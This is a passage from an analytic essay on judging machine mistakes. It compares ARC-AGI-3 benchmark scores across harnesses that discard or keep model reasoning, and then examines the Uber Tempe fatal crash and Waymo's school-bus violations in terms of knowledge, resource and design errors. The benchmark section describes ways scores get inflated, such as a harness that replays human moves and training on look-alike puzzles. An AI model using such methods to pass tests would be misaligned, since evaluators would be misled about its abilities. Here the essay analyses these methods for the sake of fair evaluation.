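| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
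| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Comparing scores from different columns is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

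### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize reports results for every setting. The runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000 with the standard harness, and between $17,000 and $24,000 with the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
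| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The gap is smallest at maximum effort, but even there it is nearly 36 points. Astra played the same games with the same training knowledge in both columns, so missing knowledge cannot explain the gap.

The difference was how much the model could keep of what it had learned during a game. A model's weights do not change while it plays, so it keeps only what is in the text that the harness passes to the next turn. If the harness discards the reasoning that led to a discovery, and the model has not written the discovery in its notes, the model has to rediscover it.

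Astra's standard accuracy rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, but with the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7% with no reasoning. The extra thinking apparently served mostly to make up for lost memory. An evaluator who had only the standard scores could easily mistake the problem for a shortage of thinking time. Lost memory may also explain why the standard score was higher with no reasoning than with low effort. A model that cannot reason privately may do more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward.

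In July, OpenAI had already blamed the harness for its models' poor scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

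OpenAI clearly benefits from this explanation, but later results from ARC Prize support it. The July comparison changed two settings at once and did not score either change alone, so it does not show how much each contributed. Four runs would show this: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both.

The finding also casts some doubt on an earlier diagnosis. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation found three recurring reasoning errors in 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Those errors may be real, but a player who keeps forgetting earlier conclusions will also seem to reason badly. Rerunning the same two models with their reasoning retained would show which errors remain.

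### Design, resources or test?

Context management can be part of the reasoner's design or one of its resources, depending on what counts as the reasoner. If the reasoner is the model alone, the harness limits its memory from outside, much as an output limit constrains it on a long puzzle. In that case, Astra's failures on the standard harness were resource errors on the levels it completed with the Provider Adapter.

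If the reasoner is the model together with its harness, the rule for what to keep is a control setting and therefore part of the design. The Provider Adapter did better at lower cost, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. OpenAI's July version also worked with roughly the same amount of context as the official harness. The standard harness therefore has a design flaw as a way of running Astra. The Foundation wrote that software, so the flaw does not count against OpenAI.

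ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and 62.7% is a correct score for that purpose. The test is at fault only if someone uses the score for another purpose, such as judging how well Astra can learn a new game when used as OpenAI's customers would use it. The better figure for that is 98.6%, at the same effort.

The standard score may still reveal a weakness in the model. ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to manage with visible notes alone, and Astra could have written down everything it needed. OpenAI replies in effect that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning visible, so the standard harness removes something they rely on. But in the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra under the same rule about notes, which suggests that a model can be better designed for this condition.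 If so, some of Astra's errors there are not reasonable mistakes. The two models also differ in their training text and probably in how much they wrote, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What else a harness can supply

A harness that keeps a model's reasoning gives the model only what it produced itself, but other harnesses supply more. To show how little a score on the public games means, the Foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model.

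A harness can also give a model a method for working out a game's rules and planning its moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Guanning Zeng, Jiani Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with two Claude models, having changed the system's design but not the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game with the second model and kept the better score.

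To test whether such methods carry over to other games, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness that helps in one game but not another may contain its builders' knowledge of the first game.

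The Foundation also concludes that models can perceive the games well enough, which would partly answer Wang's complaint about vision. The 97.1% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the Duke harness let the model run programs on earlier frames, and those programs could have picked out shapes that the model would otherwise have missed.

### Are the games equally new to everyone?

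A new game can still be of a familiar kind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this probably undermined the Foundation's earlier puzzles. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, and train on the reasoning behind solutions that pass an automatic check, repeating this millions of times. The model still hasn't seen the private puzzles, but it has practised on very similar ones.

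The Foundation's evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as a grid of numbers and correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although the prompt did not mention colours or name the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it does not show how much the training raised its score or whether anyone intended it to.

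The Foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones. This seems to have had some effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, although the private games are also harder. ARC Prize mentions that one competitor found public scores a poor guide to results on the hidden games.

Preparation can still help with hidden games, as the Foundation's own competition suggests. Tufa Labs won a trial round in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Faisal reports that it won the main competition in 2026 with 72.56%. The games were different and the underlying models had improved, so the rise is not all due to practice. But the entrants had months to build systems for this format, so it was familiar to them even though they hadn't seen the games.

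The official leaderboard is meant for models that have had no such preparation, but the Foundation cannot inspect what companies train on. The ARC-AGI-3 score cannot correct for this preparation either, because it counts only the actions taken during the game. It treats priors as equal because the designers tried to make them equal. Chollet's formula, by contrast, divides by priors as well as experience, so a model that had practised on a million similar games would need a higher score to count as equally intelligent.

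People also start these games with somewhat different amounts of relevant experience. Many adults have played video games for years and expect levels, obstacles and limited lives, and one of the public games gives the player three lives. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This does not show that Astra learns more from the same total experience, because nobody has measured how much relevant experience Astra or the human players had before their first move.

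An evaluator could test for familiarity by keeping the logic of the games and changing their form. The same hidden rules could govern a sequence of sounds, or a set of text messages with invented words. People would probably do somewhat worse at first. If a model's score fell much further than theirs, much of its success on the grids came from practice with grids. This test would also follow Wang's advice to vary the domain. A company could also train copies of one model on zero, a thousand and a million imitation games, then test them all on the same private set. The differences between their scores would show how much practice raises them.

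## Self-driving cars that met situations they were not prepared for

Public roads also confront computer systems with situations they have never met, and a mistake there can kill someone. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the data the car recorded. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.)

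### From first detection to impact

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 350 feet ahead and had started to cross from the median, where there was no crosswalk. The software predicted an object's movement partly from its type. After the radar detection, it classified her using lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the classification kept changing.

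| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
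| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The operator looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

### Positions the software discarded

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of object. But whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position doesn't show whether an object is moving, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along her lane as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

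Judging by the lane widths, she walked about 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, at a little over 5 feet per second. Extending a straight line through any two of her earlier positions at that speed would have put her in the car's lane just as the car arrived. The sensors had supplied those positions several seconds before the crash, but the software discarded them. This was a design flaw, because software that kept them would have done better with the same sensors and training. Uber changed the software to keep them after the crash.

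The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movements if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. More driving would probably not have added the missing goal, because engineers decided which goals the software could assign. Uber also knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, so the missing goal was a design flaw too. The NTSB found that Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, that their operators met people crossing outside crosswalks, and that Uber trained operators to deal with them.

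The wrong classifications are harder to sort. The software may have had too few examples of people walking bicycles at night, which would be a knowledge error, or it may have had enough examples but a poor method of combining what the sensors detected. The NTSB calls identifying objects challenging for any automated driving system, but does not describe the training data. Engineers could apply the counterfactual test by retraining the same classifier with more such examples and replaying the recorded sensor data.

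Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But it differed from the old version in several ways, so the simulation does not show which change prevented the crash. Uber also ran the simulation without an independent check.

### One second without braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software still could not prevent the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

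The software would have avoided the woman with more time, but it had already spent 4.4 seconds tracking her without predicting her path. Better use of that time would have prevented the crash, so the mistake was not a reasonable result of limited resources. NARS's mistake was also unreasonable when it spent 97 of its hundred steps on water.

Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. This fear had some basis. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking was to blame. The NTSB accepts that a brief delay may be technically reasonable. It criticizes Uber for combining the delay with a system designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which left the operator as almost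 the only protection.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had started braking at once within those limits, it would have hit the woman at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little, and the slow build-up was the bigger problem. (The estimate assumes that the brakes respond instantly.)

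The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But when a British organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. A better design was available, although it took some work. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to rank the commands.

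### The operator and the company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the decision of the pedestrian, who may have been under the influence of drugs, to cross in front of the car.

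The operator had completed three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she had enough knowledge and time. Her mistake was a lapse of attention, the kind that Stanovich and West called a performance error. But it was predictable, because people are very poor at watching for the failures of an automated system, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

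Uber had done little to guard against this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It had no dedicated safety manager. If the reasoner is the car together with its operator, depending on one poorly supervised person was a design flaw.

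### Cars that drove on past school buses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must stop and wait. In 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that one car in Austin, Texas, drove on while a student was crossing the street.

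Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

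Too little driving does not seem to have caused the fault. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. According to Waymo, the fault appeared when the software changed, and nothing suggests that the cars had less experience than before, so it would be a design flaw.

Companies often build prediction software by training it on examples, so a "new method" may include new training data as well as new rules, and the notice does not distinguish between them. The August release may not explain every violation. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that begins three months before the release. If any of them happened before the release, something else was wrong too.

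### What happened after the fix

Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The correction stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the school bus. The update also included other improvements around school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 traffic citations for the fault, all from before the update was complete.

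By late January 2026, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had been adequate and said most of the incidents had occurred after it.

The fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted nearly a year. If violations had fallen from ten a month to three, there would have been 20 before the fix and about 36 after it. To measure the effect, an evaluator would need to know how many times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. But the fix did not remove the whole problem, because violations continued after it.

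At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

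This incident would look the same as the September ones on a list of violations, but correcting the cars' priorities could not have prevented it, because the immediate cause was a human assistant's wrong answer. The car's design may also have contributed, since a different design might have kept the car waiting if its own sensors showed an extended stop arm. The investigation has not yet established why the assistant gave the wrong answer or what the car's sensors detected.

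Waymo also met the Austin school district in December 2025 to discuss gathering data on the buses' light patterns, according to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* This suggests that Waymo thought some of the remaining errors might come from a lack of experience. By November 2026, the company had reported receiving no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

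The record shows that the first software fix was not enough, but not whether the new data cured the fault. Waymo may also have changed its software again or given its remote assistants better instructions. Schools close for the summer, and a violation does not always lead to a citation. Waymo could test whether the new data made the difference by replaying recorded encounters with school buses through two versions of the current software, one trained with the new light patterns and one without them.

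### Working as built

Safety engineers divide such failures differently, using two international standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that does not do what its specification requires. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even without a malfunction, because their specification leaves something out or they do not perform well enough. Its first version appeared in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash.

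Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would have found little to repair. Under ISO 21448, the lack of a crossing goal is a gap in the specification, and the unstable classification is a limit on performance. Waymo's fault in the autumn of 2025 also fits this standard better, because nothing had broken and the software had given one aim priority over a more important one.

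A gap in the specification is usually a design flaw, but inadequate performance may be a knowledge error, a resource error or a design flaw. Under ISO 21448, a car that works as built can still be unsafe, but engineers have to find the cause of the problem before they can choose a remedy.

The standard also asks developers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an operator who trusts the automation too much, and to search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. This search is especially relevant to missing experience. Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks, but it may not have known that its software would confuse a person pushing a bicycle with a vehicle. More testing away from public roads might have revealed this.

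### Who chose the experience?

Some people would say that a machine's missing experience can never excuse its mistakes. A child does not choose where to grow up, but a car's builders choose its training data and the streets where it drives. If the training data includes too few people pushing bicycles, the builders could have collected more examples or kept the car away from places where people do this. On this view, experience is part of the design, so every knowledge error is a design flaw.

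The two cases support the first half of this argument. Uber chose to test in Tempe at night and at speeds of up to 45 mph. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it kept to a one-mile loop and a 25 mph limit. Waymo also had a choice. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a request that Waymo stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars could obey the law. According to the school district, Waymo refused.

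The second half does not follow, because an evaluator has to judge separately whether the car responded as well as a well-designed car with the same experience could have, and whether its builders should have put it on that road with so little experience.

In a hypothetical case, two identical cars fail to recognise a type of road barrier because their training data had no examples of it. In the first car's city, workers put up the barriers overnight, so nobody could have included them in the data. In the second car's city, the barriers have stood for years, but the company skipped those streets to save money. If no better design would have recognised the barrier without examples, the mistake is reasonable in both cars, though only the second company is to blame.

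If we called the second car badly designed, its engineers might replace a learning method that works well. The useful remedies are to collect examples of the barriers and to keep the car off those streets until it has learned them. Keeping it off the streets doesn't change its design, experience or resources, but only avoids a task it can't yet do.

The cars' builders are bounded reasoners too, and we can judge them by the same standard. They cannot foresee every situation, and they have limited time and money for testing. A company's mistake may be reasonable if a careful company with the same information would have done the same thing. Uber's case was different, at least regarding people crossing outside crosswalks, because Uber was already training its operators to expect them.

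A car's reasonable mistake does not excuse the company behind it, though the company might use this separation to argue that nobody is at fault. The NTSB similarly expected Uber's software to have limitations because it was still in development, so it wanted the company to add other layers of protection. The less a car has learned, the stronger the case for a second operator, a lower speed or an emergency braking system that stays on.

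### Judging without the outcome

Both judgments depend on what information the car and the company had before the crash, and hindsight bias makes this hard to reconstruct. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 by having people read about unfamiliar historical events and estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred judged it more likely than people who were not told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

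Outcome bias is slightly different in that it affects how people judge a decision even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. The students had the same information about the risks in each version of a case, but they rated the decision better when the patient survived than when the patient died.

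On her first loop of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Nobody was crossing, and nothing happened. That look was five times as long as the one before the crash and at least as reckless, but without the crash nobody would have investigated it. Outcome bias can also make people too lenient. Waymo has pointed out that none of its school-bus violations led to a collision, but a car that drives on while a student is crossing has made a serious mistake whether or not it hits anyone.

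A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how easy it is to think of a better decision in hindsight. In January 2026, a child ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

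With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her. (When braking is constant, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, slightly less than 16².) This alone doesn't show that 17 mph was too fast, because almost any collision could have been prevented by driving at some other speed. Whether the design was at fault depends on how fast a car should drive past double-parked vehicles outside a school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, before anyone has run out. If the answer is 17 mph, this was probably a reasonable mistake, since the car could not see the child until she emerged. If the answer is 10 mph, the design was at fault, even on days when no child appeared. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones.

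Investigators can guard against these biases by reconstructing the situation moment by moment, using only the information available at each point. The NTSB did this when it asked what an attentive operator could have seen in Tempe. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the driver knew somebody would be there. The NTSB based its estimate on the crash itself. It reasoned that the car was still coming out of a bend when its radar first detected the woman, and that drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. It therefore allowed that even an attentive operator might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact.

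Another safeguard is to hide the outcome from reviewers. An investigator could take recordings of several hundred drives, only a few of which ended in a crash, cut each one just before the critical moment, and ask reviewers what the car should do next. Reviewers who approved of a car's speed in the harmless recordings could not then condemn the same speed in the one where a child ran out. The harmless recordings would also show how often the car had made the same mistake without crashing. Such a review of Uber's drives could have shown how many other pedestrians the software had lost track of on its 50,000 trips along that road.
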